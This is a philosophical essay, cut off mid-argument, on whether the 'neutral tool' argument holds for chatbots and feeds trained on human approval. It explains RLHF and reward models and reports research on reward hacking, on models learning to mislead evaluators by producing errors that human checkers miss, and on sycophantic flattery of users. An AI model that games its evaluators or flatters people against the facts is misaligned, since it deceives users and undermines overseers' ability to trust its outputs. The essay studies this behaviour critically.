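# Does the neutral tool argument hold for systems trained on human judgment?

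## The neutral tool argument and how systems are trained on human judgment

The neutral tool argument is that no tool is good or bad in itself, so whoever uses a tool deserves the blame or praise for the result. People have made this argument about guns, satellite navigation and algorithms, and they now make it about chatbots and recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next. Developers make these newer products differently from most older ones, by repeatedly adjusting them according to how people react to what they produce.

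### The argument in two steps

The usual example of a neutral tool is a hammer. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reports a remark attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky that a person can use a hammer to build a house or crush a skull. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, uses the example of a knife, which can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one.

Philosophers call the opening claim the neutrality thesis. It holds that technological artifacts do not themselves embody moral values, and that only their use can be good or bad. Heyndels points out that both sides tend to treat it as a claim about every possible artifact. A critic can therefore refute it with one artifact that embodies a value, even if hammers do not, and the hammer example settles very little about chatbots. Most philosophers of technology find the thesis hard to maintain, as the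 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* explains, because people design artifacts for particular functions, and a thing designed for one goal serves other goals badly or not at all.

The other half of the argument is that if the artifact has no values, the user is responsible for what happens. Joseph Pitt, the philosopher who has defended neutrality most fully, writes in a line Miller quotes, "You can't blame the machine."

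The responsibility claim does not simply follow from the neutrality thesis. If the machine is not to blame, the blame may fall on the user, the seller, the designer or the company that chose what to build. Miller observes that weapons companies and dealers use neutrality to escape responsibility by presenting themselves as mere suppliers of tools. A person can also reject the neutrality thesis and still place the blame on people. Heyndels, for example, argues that technology can carry values but that people, including its makers, remain the proper targets of blame.

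An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses the philosopher David Morrow's definition of neutrality. Roughly, a technology is neutral if it can have bad consequences only when people have vicious preferences about its use or when decent people use it in ignorance. The essay objects that including ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish, and suggests that only blameworthy ignorance should count. This hardly matters for a hammer, because its owner can see what it hit, but it matters much more if the way a product was made is related to what its users fail to notice.

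OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023) rejects the argument that AI is neutral and that lawmakers should therefore regulate its uses and leave its design alone. The essay describes such remarks as common in the debate about AI.

### How a system learns from people's reactions

A hammer is a passive tool, meaning an artifact whose behavior nobody adjusted in response to people's reactions to it. Developers do adjust chatbots and recommender systems this way, in a loop. People see the system's outputs and react, and the developer records each reaction as a number or a choice. A model then learns to predict how people would react to outputs that nobody has seen yet. The developer adjusts the system to raise the predicted reaction, and the loop can start again with the new outputs. The number that the adjustment raises is the training signal. Anyone whose rating, click or change of belief goes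 into it is a judge, even if they don't know it.

For chatbots, the best-known version of the loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers adjust a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating those people, score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual order of training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question, so they train it further on examples of questions with good answers. They collect human preferences only after that, typically by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better.

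People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer that the training will generate. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and then scores outputs in people's place. The standard method turns choices into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B receive the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

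P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 percent. Training sets the scores so that these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true, and Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

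In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the ideal solution for balancing the score against this penalty, which practical algorithms approximate. In that solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the developer optimizes for the score.

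Depending on β, training can turn a moderate preference among the judges into an answer the model almost always gives. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A leads by one point, so that people choose it 73 percent of the time. With β = 1, the trained model also gives A 73 percent of the time. With β = 3, it gives A 95 percent of the time.

Human approval is seldom the only training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several qualities that the company's training rewards: correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and approval from users. The weight given to each affects how the model behaves. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. Some developers use another AI model's verdicts instead of human raters'. According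 to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Arguments about training on human judgment therefore apply only partly to current chatbots, and outsiders cannot tell to what extent.

### Approval, engagement and changes of belief

Developers can record human judgment in quite different ways, and the differences bear on how far a reaction can be trusted as a verdict.

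Approval is the most direct. A person looks at an output and says whether it is good. Some judges are raters, whom developers pay to score outputs under detailed instructions. Others are ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick one of two answers a chatbot shows side by side. Raters are expensive, and what they like in a controlled setting may not match what users need. Users are plentiful and know what they wanted, but they are grading answers to their own questions, often about their own opinions and plans. Lambert mentions that researchers have not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. The worry is that this person will reward flattery. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals in an April 2025 update, and later wrote that this kind of feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

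A user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button usually cannot tell how the company will use the rating. Some companies train models on these ratings and others use them only to compare models, so the same click adds the user's judgment to the training of some products but not others.

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. Instead of asking people for their opinions, the developer observes what they do and treats it as a sign of what they value. A recommender system built on this signal predicts which items someone will click or keep watching and places those items first. Chatbot users leave similar signals, and Lambert's examples include asking for the answer again, closing the tab or writing an angry message. This behavior is ambiguous, since a closed tab can mean that the answer was useless or that it was exactly what the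 person needed.

To train a system to persuade, a developer rewards it for changing people's beliefs. The developer asks someone how strongly they agree with a statement, lets them talk with the system, and asks again. The shift between the two answers is the score. It measures the system's effect on the person's judgment, not the person's evaluation of the output, and a shift toward a false belief counts as much as a shift toward a true one.

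### When the signal and the aim come apart

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short program that tells whether a given year is a leap year. The chatbot writes one that checks only whether the year is divisible by four. The person tries 2023, 2024 and 2028, gets three correct results, and approves the program. But it is wrong for years such as 1900 and 2100, which are divisible by four but are not leap years.

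*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The first is what the developer wants, which here is a program that is right about every year. Researchers can sometimes establish this with experts who have no time limit, but that is too expensive at the scale of training. The second is what people score highly, and people work under time pressure, take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. The third is what the training rewards, usually the output of a reward model built from people's scores. The leap-year program fails on the first and does well on the other two. A reward model trained on quick checks like this one will tend to score such programs highly, because it inherits the weaknesses of the people it imitates.

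A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody really wants. Human ratings are a proxy for quality, and a reward model's score is a proxy for human ratings. A proxy can be a good guide as long as nobody optimizes it. For example, most programs that pass a few sensible checks are probably correct, so approval and correctness go together. Training that optimizes the proxy removes the errors people notice, because those lower the score, but the errors people miss aren't penalized and can stay or even spread.

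This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert writes that in RLHF, the reward model's score typically keeps climbing throughout training, while the real quality of the answers rises for a time, levels off and then declines. He considers this unavoidable because the score comes from a learned imitation of human taste, though developers can limit it.

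Reward hacking means raising the training signal without doing better at what the signal was meant to measure. It can be obvious to anyone watching. In an example that Wen and colleagues cite, a boat in a video game earned points by circling and hitting the same target again and again. Likewise, a chatbot may repeat rare scraps of text that a faulty reward model scores highly, and a reader will spot the nonsense at once. The leap-year program is worse because the person who checked it is satisfied. Wen and colleagues make the same distinction. People can recognize and reject an output that exploits only the automatic score, but they miss the error when the output also exploits weaknesses in human judgment. The researchers ran an experiment with human evaluators to find out whether ordinary RLHF produces errors of this kind.

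A related failing is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or affirming a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Shapira and colleagues show how RLHF could cause it. If people prefer answers that agree with them even when they are mistaken, the reward model can learn to score agreement above correction, and optimization then makes agreement more common. But RLHF may not be the main source in practice. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. Before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after it. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by about four percentage points on average.

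The two results are compatible. One gives the condition under which preference training makes a model more sycophantic, and the other measures the size of that effect in particular models. Together they suggest some caution about blaming the raters, because a good part of a chatbot's sycophancy may come from text and example answers that developers selected before any rater compared two responses.

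People disagree about whether the neutral tool argument holds for a product whose makers adjusted it to win human approval, attention or belief. Defenders argue that such a system is a tool like any other, and that its users are responsible for what they do with it. Many critics argue that no product is neutral, and that trained systems differ from bridges and guns only in degree. Others argue that training on human judgment makes these systems different in kind, because it can favor errors that the human judges fail to see.

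## The case that tools are neutral and their users answer for them

Joseph Pitt defends neutrality in a 2014 chapter titled "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill." Heyndels reconstructs its argument in two premises. The first is that if an artifact embodied a moral value, people would be able to identify that value empirically, by examining the artifact. The second is that they never can. The conclusion is that no artifact embodies a moral value.

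The argument depends on what a value is. For Pitt, a value is a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and the endorsement has to motivate action. Someone who values road safety, for instance, prefers a world with fewer crashes and acts to bring it about. Pitt is a pragmatist, and pragmatists think a distinction is empty unless it makes a practical difference.

Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges on Long Island. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had built the parkway overpasses too low for buses to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport from reaching the beaches. Other scholars dispute the history, but Pitt's argument works even if Moses had exactly this intention. Pitt asks where anyone can see that intention in the drawings. A drawing gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed,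 and he sees no principled way to call the first number a racist value and the second a mere measurement. He finds only bricks, stones and pavement on the road itself, and concludes that the racism was in Moses.

Miller answers that identifying something empirically rarely means just looking. Winner began by asking why the overpasses were so low, and people find the values in an artifact by asking for the reasons behind it. Physicists also have to interpret what they observe. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's evidence for the electron would be little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

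### Strong and weak neutrality

Pitt's two premises support a strong thesis, that artifacts cannot embody values. Heyndels distinguishes this from a weak thesis, that artifacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out.

*On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) quotes Pitt as mainly defending a third claim, that even if artifacts could embody values, each would embody too many for this to tell us anything. His example is his own university's football stadium. The president may see prestige in it, the players a route to a professional career, and somebody else an insult to the purpose of a university. Costa and Andrade reply that people's reasons for building or liking a thing do not determine what it is for, so a chair is for sitting on even if somebody throws it.

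An artifact can have too many values to single one out without those values adding up to zero. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add them up, or that the sum would be zero for every artifact. OEB Insights raises another problem, using the example of nuclear power, which has civilian and military uses. Its essay calls such a technology static, because forces push it in opposite directions, but not neutral. The technology stays still only while those forces are balanced.

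The weak thesis matters because people often rely on it without stating it. The science writer Philip Ball points out in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology* that talk of "dual use" can imply neutrality even when the speaker would not openly defend it. Showing that a product's design favors neither good nor bad uses is much harder than showing that it has both.

### Does Pitt win by definition?

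Pitt accepts that he would prove nothing by simply declaring that values are not the sort of thing artifacts can have. Miller charges that Pitt's definition of values comes close to doing this. It treats a value as an endorsement that motivates action, which is a state of mind, and bridges don't have minds. Anyone who accepts the definition has therefore agreed that bridges have no values before examining how any bridge was designed.

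Heyndels agrees that the definition begs the question but thinks Miller objects to the wrong premise. In Heyndels's view, the definition guarantees the premise that nobody can identify embodied values, but doesn't undermine the premise that such values would have to be identifiable. Heyndels adds that Pitt confuses values, such as fairness, with the act of endorsing them.

Miller defines a value differently, as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition leaves open whether an artifact can embody a value. It also allows for values that don't motivate anyone to act, since a person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any.

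A defender can answer the mathematics example by using a distinction Heyndels suggests between thick values, which motivate action, and thin ones, which people only appreciate. Pitt could restrict his thesis to thick values. But this would not remove the circularity, because an endorsement that motivates action still needs a mind.

It would be better to drop the definition and defend the second premise directly. A full physical description of a bridge includes its mass, shape and materials but no values, whatever values turn out to be. Heyndels replies that the description also leaves out what the bridge is for, yet historians and sociologists routinely investigate the functions of artifacts. Positive accounts of how artifacts carry values often start from this point.

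The safest way to defend the neutrality of tools is to stop arguing about whether they embody values. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) accept that artifacts influence what people do and sometimes affect how we should judge those actions morally. They deny only that artifacts are moral agents or bear responsibility. A fountain pen slows writers down, which gives them more time to think, and a path through an Alpine valley affects where walkers go, but neither the pen nor the path intends anything. Peterson and Spahn call this view the Weak Neutrality Thesis, though it doesn't mean that values cancel out. It is much harder to refute than Pitt's view, and it is enough to support his remark that you can't blame the machine.

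The view could fail if machines became agents. The IEET essay allows that neutrality will look less plausible once technology acts on preferences of its own, and judges that this is close but has not happened yet. Chatbots can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, but a defender can still say that carrying out a task is different from having a purpose of one's own.

None of this singles out the user, though. Peterson and Spahn's defense of neutrality and Pitt's can both put the responsibility on the people who made the product. For Peterson and Spahn, the active party behind an artifact's effects is the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell it. In a chapter of Robson and Tsou's essay collection *Technology Ethics* (2023), Pitt discusses facial recognition programs that had trouble identifying Black people. Costa and Andrade report that he traces the bias to the programmers,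 who trained the programs with biased instructions and data.

### Chatbots and feeds as reflections of choice

The mathematician Hannah Fry, whom Heyndels quotes, extends neutrality to software: "No object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself." Her examples are GPS, which began as military technology and now helps deliver pizzas, and pop music, which torturers have played on repeat.

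A defender of chatbots and recommender systems can go further, because people's choices go into making these systems as well as using them. A rater picks the better of two answers, or a viewer keeps watching, and the system learns to produce more of what people chose. On this view, a feed is full of quarrels because its audience clicks on quarrels, and blaming the feed is like blaming an opinion poll for its results. A critic might object that a reward model ranks answers and so embodies values in Miller's sense. The defender can reply that the ranking records the raters' values, as a poll records the voters', and that the model has none of its own.

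Users have some control as well. Many chatbots accept standing instructions, so a person tired of compliments can ask for blunt criticism. Many feeds let people mute an account or hide a post, and anyone can close the app. A person who stays and changes nothing has arguably chosen what they get. The same chatbot can draft a letter of condolence or a fake message from a bank, and the same feed can spread a flood warning or a rumor. Some courts have treated recommendation algorithms as neutral on similar grounds.

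An essay published by AI and Faith objects that a hammer makes no claims about the world and a chatbot does. When someone asks whether to leave a marriage, the answer has to draw on some framework of values. A defender can reply that the values belong to the message, not the machine that delivers it. Miller considers this reply for road signs, where it separates a neutral sign from the warning painted on it, and answers that only a sign with the right physical features can warn anyone. The separation is harder still for a chatbot, because the training that makes it a chatbot also shapes what it will say, whereas a sign can be blank before someone paints it.

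The comparison with a poll also has a weakness, because "what people chose" can refer to different people. A feed learns partly from the user's own clicks, so it may fairly reflect that user's behavior, but most of the choices that trained a chatbot were made by other people. A flattering answer may reflect what raters preferred, which is a reason to look at the raters, or the company that hired them, before blaming the user. The settings help only users who have noticed a problem, and someone who believes a chatbot's praise of their business plan has no reason to ask for blunter criticism.

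### Three conditions for holding the user responsible

Even if no chatbot or feed has values, several people besides the user could be responsible for a harm. The neutral tool argument shows that the user is responsible only if three further conditions hold. A hammer normally meets them so easily that people don't think to state them.

The first assumption is that the user sets the purpose. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* describes the neutral view of guns as holding that all that matters is who uses them and for what purpose. Miller mentions a workplace toilet seat that is uncomfortable so that the employees who use it spend less time there and more time working, which is their employer's purpose rather than their own.

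Designers can also make some uses easier than others. In *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of "Thinking about"*, a review of an earlier book by Pitt, Allchin (2000) grants that a baseball bat may be neutral, but contrasts it with a gun that is harder for a child to kill with because its two-part trigger requires adult-sized hands. A person who asks a chatbot for a scam email has plainly set the purpose. Someone who opens a feed to pass ten minutes has also set a purpose, but the company may have a different one, such as keeping that person there for an hour.

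The user must also be able to judge the result. Pitt's own account of rational technology relies on this. Allchin explains that Pitt wants people to monitor what they build, learn from experience and correct their mistakes, as engineers did with the faulty optics of the Hubble Space Telescope. Astronomers could see that Hubble's pictures were blurred, but the owner of a carbon monoxide alarm that fails to sound sees nothing wrong, and we don't usually say the owner should have noticed.

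Chatbot users can judge some answers but not others. They can tell whether a limerick is funny, but a person who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually asks because they don't know. *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024) condemns testing chatbots on the public, along with the small print, as an attempt to shift all responsibility onto users. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes gives users a reason to check important answers elsewhere, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

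The last, less obvious condition is that the way the tool was made must have no systematic link to the mistakes people make in judging it. This independence condition matters even for careful users, because nobody catches every error.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot's answers to a set of questions contain 100 errors, and a user who checks them notices 80. The developer then trains the chatbot on the approval of people who check answers the way this user does. Training removes 70 of the 80 errors they notice and none of the 20 they miss. When the user asks the same questions again, 30 errors remain, and the user notices 10.

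The chatbot has improved a great deal, but the user, who used to catch four errors in five, now catches one in three. A user who still relies on the old rate and finds 10 errors will assume that two or three slipped through, when 20 did. If the training had removed 70 percent of both kinds of error, the user would have caught 24 of the remaining 30, and the old rate would still apply.

A forger deliberately breaks the independence condition by working on a banknote until shopkeepers accept it. A shopkeeper who examined the note with ordinary care is not to blame for taking it, even though the shopkeeper decided freely. Unlike the forger, nobody in the chatbot example meant to deceive. The developer wanted fewer errors and got them. But the user's ignorance is still much like the shopkeeper's.

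The neutral tool argument is most persuasive when the misuse is deliberate. A fraudster who asks for a convincing fake bank message is responsible for the fraud, even if the message contains an error that the fraudster missed, although the company may share the blame if it could easily have refused the request. The argument is weaker when the user is misled. A defender can reply that users should then check in other ways, for example by running a program on difficult cases or asking a doctor. That is reasonable advice, but people will follow it only if they know that their ordinary checks have become less reliable.

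## The case that every product carries values and trained systems differ only in degree

Many critics reject the neutral tool argument even for ordinary products. They argue that trained systems differ only in degree, because ordinary products also carry values and companies were adjusting them to customers' reactions long before anyone used machine learning to do it.

### How a product can carry a value

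Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that machines and structures can have political qualities, and that people can judge them on these as well as on efficiency. Moses's low overpasses became the famous example, but the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here because, according to Winner, it hurt small farmers without any plot against them. Only large farms could afford the machine, and he reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

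Miller points out that, for Winner, values may belong to a whole type of technology or only to particular examples of it. Moses's plan is a reason to object to his overpasses, but not to bridges in general. Likewise, one model's tendency to flatter users is evidence about that model, not about every chatbot.

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, describes the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes's account, in which an artifact embodies a value if it can contribute to that value because someone designed it to do so. Sea dikes embody safety because engineers design them to protect people from floods, and the dikes do protect them. Speed bumps embody safety for the same reason. A kitchen knife may help someone eat well, but it doesn't embody health because nobody designs ordinary knives for that purpose.

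Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, explains that van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish among the value designers intend, the value the artifact embodies and the value people get from it in practice. For example, engineers may intend a speed bump to make a street safer and build it well, but drivers may make the street more dangerous by swerving around it.

Klenk objects that this account fixes an artifact's values at the design stage, although people constantly find new uses for old things. It also makes the values hard to discover, because nobody can tell by looking at a wooden object whether its designer chose wood to save money, to buy locally or to make the object pleasant to touch. Trained systems add another difficulty, because a developer who rewards approval doesn't normally design a chatbot to flatter people. On this account, even a very flattering chatbot would not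 embody a preference for flattery over truth.

Klenk's own account relies on affordances rather than designers' intentions. Affordances are the actions an object makes possible or more likely for particular users in particular circumstances. A chair, for instance, affords carrying only to someone strong enough to lift it. On this account, an artifact embodies a value when there is moral reason to welcome or oppose what it affords. An AK-47 makes killing easy and is therefore morally bad, even if nobody ever fires it.

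A spoon also makes killing possible, though very slowly, as in a comic film that Klenk discusses. Few people would conclude that spoons are evil, so the account needs a way to separate strong affordances from weak ones. Tollon proposes grading them by their force, which depends partly on the biases that people bring to an object. In one of Tollon's examples, participation among eligible private-sector workers in Britain rose by 37 percent after pension plans began to enroll them automatically and let them opt out. Tollon also mentions recommender systems that suggest problematic content. If force is what matters, pension plans and recommender systems can be graded on the same scale.

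Heyndels keeps a role for intentions but adds functions that nobody intended. An effect can explain why people keep or go on making an artifact even if they don't notice the effect. A totem pole may survive because it strengthens a group's identity, even if no one in the group knows this. Heyndels also counts harmful effects that don't explain why the artifact exists. An HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's, which was unfair even if its makers meant no harm. The makers may still be to blame, because ignorance can be negligent.

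Miller describes a similar fault in an older product. Photo laboratories calibrated their colors with a standard card that showed a white woman, so their prints often got darker skin wrong. This is quite close to training on human judgment, because the laboratories adjusted their output to match a reference that left some people out.

Miller argues that values in technology matter because material things last. Moses's overpasses remained after attitudes to segregation changed. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people with disabilities, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. Software can last too. In 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still helped control the US nuclear arsenal.

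This last argument fits chatbots badly, because a company can replace a chatbot's model overnight, and the chatbot's values may change before outsiders have worked out what they were. Klenk's and Heyndels's accounts extend more easily to trained systems, since neither requires anyone to have wanted the harmful trait.

### When a technology makes something easier

A defender of neutral tools could accept all of this and still blame the user whenever something goes wrong. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, tries to rebut this. Under Morrow's definition of neutrality, one case in which decent, informed people cause harm is enough to refute the claim that tools are neutral.

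In Morrow's model, an invention reduces what people must give up to reach some goal, including money, time and emotional effort. Morrow imagines Iris, a musical theater lover who lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a local show is worth 5, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. The six-hour round trip leaves her with 4 points from Broadway, so she chooses the local show. A fast train then cuts the journey to an hour each way. Broadway now leaves her with 8 points, so she goes there instead, although her preferences haven't changed.

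The same mechanism can leave everyone worse off. A community that fishes by traditional methods can hardly empty a large fishery, but industrial equipment makes this easy. Once most boats are taking too much, a single crew that holds back loses income without saving the fish. Television can harm even a person acting alone. It is rewarding right away, while the benefits of learning an instrument or attending a community meeting come much later, and most people give immediate rewards too much weight. The problems also make each other worse, because the more people stay home, the less reason anyone has to go out.

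Morrow answers the objection that the fishers are selfish and the viewers are weak-willed by arguing that morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice achieves almost nothing, and that impatience is a foible, not a vice. Even if these traits were vices, nearly everyone has them, so blaming them for the harm would be like blaming human biology for the effects of a toxic insecticide.

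The IEET essay puts more blame on users. Its author thinks that a fisher who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame, as does a person who knowingly spends a whole afternoon on Netflix. That seems right, but it gives little support to the neutral tool argument, which requires the user to bear all the blame. The author also notes that technology can push people toward good behavior. For instance, cheaper monitoring makes a fishing quota easier to enforce.

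Morrow's model applies easily to newer products. With a feed, a few minutes of distraction takes almost no effort. A chatbot makes reassurance easier to get than it would be from a friend, who might be asleep or might disagree.

Morrow does not conclude that inventors should answer for every bad effect of their inventions. They often can't predict the effects, and fear of punishment would discourage them from inventing anything. But predicting which of two designs will do less harm is often easier. Morrow's example is an online service with information about political candidates. If the service is hard to use, well-funded interest groups will use it and the average voter won't. An easier version would help some ordinary voters as well.

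### Products adjusted by trial and error

Bridges and dikes are passive tools, but a product can stop being passive without machine learning. In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), for example, the advertising writer Claude Hopkins described how advertisers ran different versions of an advertisement with marked coupons, so that each reply showed which version had prompted it. They kept the version that brought in the most replies, whether or not they could explain why. A tabloid editor who studies which front pages sell does much the same with less precise data.

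Cigarette makers also learned from sales. In 1973, when R. J. Reynolds was losing market share to Marlboro, its researchers compared the chemistry of cigarette smoke with sales figures. They connected Marlboro's success to less acidic smoke, which gives nicotine more impact. Smokers had been choosing Marlboro for years before its rival worked out this explanation.

Political campaigns do this too. Joshua Green reported in *The Science Behind Those Obama Campaign E-Mails* (2012) that Barack Obama's reelection campaign tested as many as 18 versions of a fundraising email before sending the winner to millions of people. One of their most successful subject lines was "Hey." The staff were bad at predicting which version would win, so they kept testing.

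Even ordinary software can build up adjustments that nobody remembers making. Miller quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who says old code looks messy because many of its strange lines fix problems that users once ran into. The programmers who maintain the code no longer know what those lines are for.

In these cases, advertisers and campaign staff often didn't know why their products worked. This weakens one common reason for treating AI as unprecedented, that its developers don't fully understand why it behaves as it does. But the advertisers and campaign staff could read every word of the winning advertisement or email, whereas no developer can read everything a chatbot writes.

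### Slot machines as the closest precedent

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied gamblers and the gambling industry in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the regular players she met cared less about winning than about staying in "the machine zone," a state of absorption in which they stopped thinking about time, money and other people. The industry measured a form of engagement it called "time on device," which was how long customers played.

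Some of the design is arithmetic. Suppose a mechanical slot machine has three reels with 22 stops each, and one stop on each reel shows the jackpot symbol. The jackpot then comes up once in 10,648 spins (22 × 22 × 22). In 1984 an inventor patented a way around this limit. A computer picks each reel's stop from a longer list, known as a virtual reel, and turns the visible reel to match. If each list has 64 entries and only one is the jackpot, the jackpot comes up once in 262,144 spins, but the player still sees 22 stops on each reel.

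Designers can also give extra entries to the blank stops beside the jackpot symbol, so that the symbol lands just above or below the winning line far more often than the visible reel suggests. Players see a near miss and may feel they almost won. Later video machines let people bet on many lines at once. A player who bets a dollar and gets back 30 cents has lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes the lights and plays the sounds of a win.

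Schüll also describes how casinos used loyalty cards to record individual play. Some tried to estimate how much a customer could lose before leaving, and sent an employee over with a small gift at about that point. She calls the relationship between players and the industry "asymmetric collusion." Players want the zone and companies want revenue, so the same adjustments can serve both, but the players bear most of the harm. A designer can try to increase time on device without intending to cause addiction.

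The slot machine is a precedent because it already breaks the independence condition. Near misses keep people playing partly because people misread them, so a company that keeps whatever lengthens play will tend to keep designs that players misread. Breaking this condition is therefore not enough to show that training on human judgment creates a new kind of product.

The comparison is limited because a virtual reel is a list that an engineer wrote and an inspector can read, while a tendency to flatter is harder to find in a chatbot's billions of numbers. In 1989, Nevada regulators ruled against machines made by the company Universal that first determined that a player had lost and then picked a near miss to display, but they continued to allow virtual reels. They could distinguish the two because they could see how each machine produced its near misses.

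### Who holds the degree view of AI

The claim that every product carries values has plenty of support. OEB Insights holds that designers build every technology around some values, and that even the choice between chopsticks and forks involves values. Heyndels defends the weaker claim that some artifacts carry values, which is enough for the view that trained systems differ only in degree if those artifacts include cigarettes and slot machines.

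Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, come close to a degree view of AI itself. They say AI is more prone to carry values than other technology because it makes decisions. Pitt links values to choosing between options, and they point out that an AI agent makes such choices, while a bridge does not. They hold that a technology carries a value if its design alone gives good reason to expect results in line with that value. Such reasons can be stronger or weaker, so this definition leaves room for degrees.

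However, the ability to make decisions could just as well count as a difference in kind. Swoboda and Lauwaert are also mainly interested in values that developers add on purpose. They cite evidence from text-based games, where AI agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. This supports their claim that developers can give AI good values, but it is little evidence about traits that emerge from training without anyone choosing them. Tollon's idea of force is more useful for understanding such traits, because it concerns how an artifact affects people and not what its makers wanted.

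*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and predicts that it will transform society gradually as people and organizations adapt. The essay is about how quickly AI spreads and how much control people keep over it, so it is not a statement of the degree view, though it may sound like one. Someone could agree with all of it and still think that training on approval makes chatbots different in kind from earlier products.

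Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the neutral tool argument on deliberate misuse. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model doesn't have, such as whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to lie outside the model. But they also take discrimination and other social harms from AI seriously, so they aren't defending neutrality.

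### Speed, personalization and new content

Defenders of the degree view still have to account for how fast developers can now adjust a product. Hopkins's advertisers had to wait for the mail, while a reward model can score thousands of answers in the time a person reads one. Speed is a matter of degree, but it can change who can keep up. People learned to distrust advertisements over decades, with help from journalists, consumer groups and laws on false claims, whereas users of a chatbot may have only months to learn its weaknesses before the company replaces it with a model that has different ones.

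Personalization also makes it harder for people to warn each other. Readers of a 1920s newspaper all saw the same advertisements, so a skeptical reader could point out a trick to the neighbors. Casinos later tailored gifts to individual gamblers, but two people at the same machine still played the same game. Two people who open the same app today may see different feeds, and neither can easily find out what the other saw.

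The ability to generate new content is the feature of trained systems that is hardest to match with an older product. A slot machine selects from results its designers listed in advance, and a traditional feed selects from things people have posted. A chatbot writes answers that may be new and that only one person may ever read. An inspector can test a sample but can't approve every answer beforehand.

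The nearest precedent for a chatbot is a door-to-door salesman rather than another product. He improvises for each customer, watches the customer's face and remembers what worked. He can be as quick and personal as a chatbot, but he visits only a few homes a day. A defender of the degree view can say that a chatbot combines the salesman's skills with the reach of a newspaper, which calls for stricter rules but doesn't make it a new kind of thing. But the salesman usually knows when he is exaggerating, so a customer who finds out has someone to blame. When a chatbot exaggerates, it's possible that nobody at the company has read the sentence and that the customer it misled is the only person who has.

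## The case that training on human judgment makes a difference in kind

Speed, reach and personalization all come in degrees, so anyone who thinks trained systems differ in kind from older products has to say what would count as one. Some writers point to the machine's abilities. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, see many continuities between AI and earlier technology but think AI's combination of intelligence and autonomy raises new problems. Swoboda and Lauwaert emphasize AI's ability to make decisions. Both answers lead to a long dispute about whether a machine really decides anything.

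A definition based on the user's reasoning avoids this dispute. A trained system differs in kind from a passive tool if an inference that the user can soundly make about the tool is unsound for the system. The relevant inference is that if I usually catch most faults and found hardly any here, hardly any are left.

This inference relies on the independence condition. Training on human judgment can break that condition, as it did for the chatbot user who went from catching four in five errors to one in three.

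### The argument step by step

1. The neutral tool argument holds users responsible for bad results partly because users can check what a tool gives them before they rely on it.
2. Training on human judgment favors outputs that pass the judges' checks, whether they pass because they are good or because the judges miss what is wrong with them.
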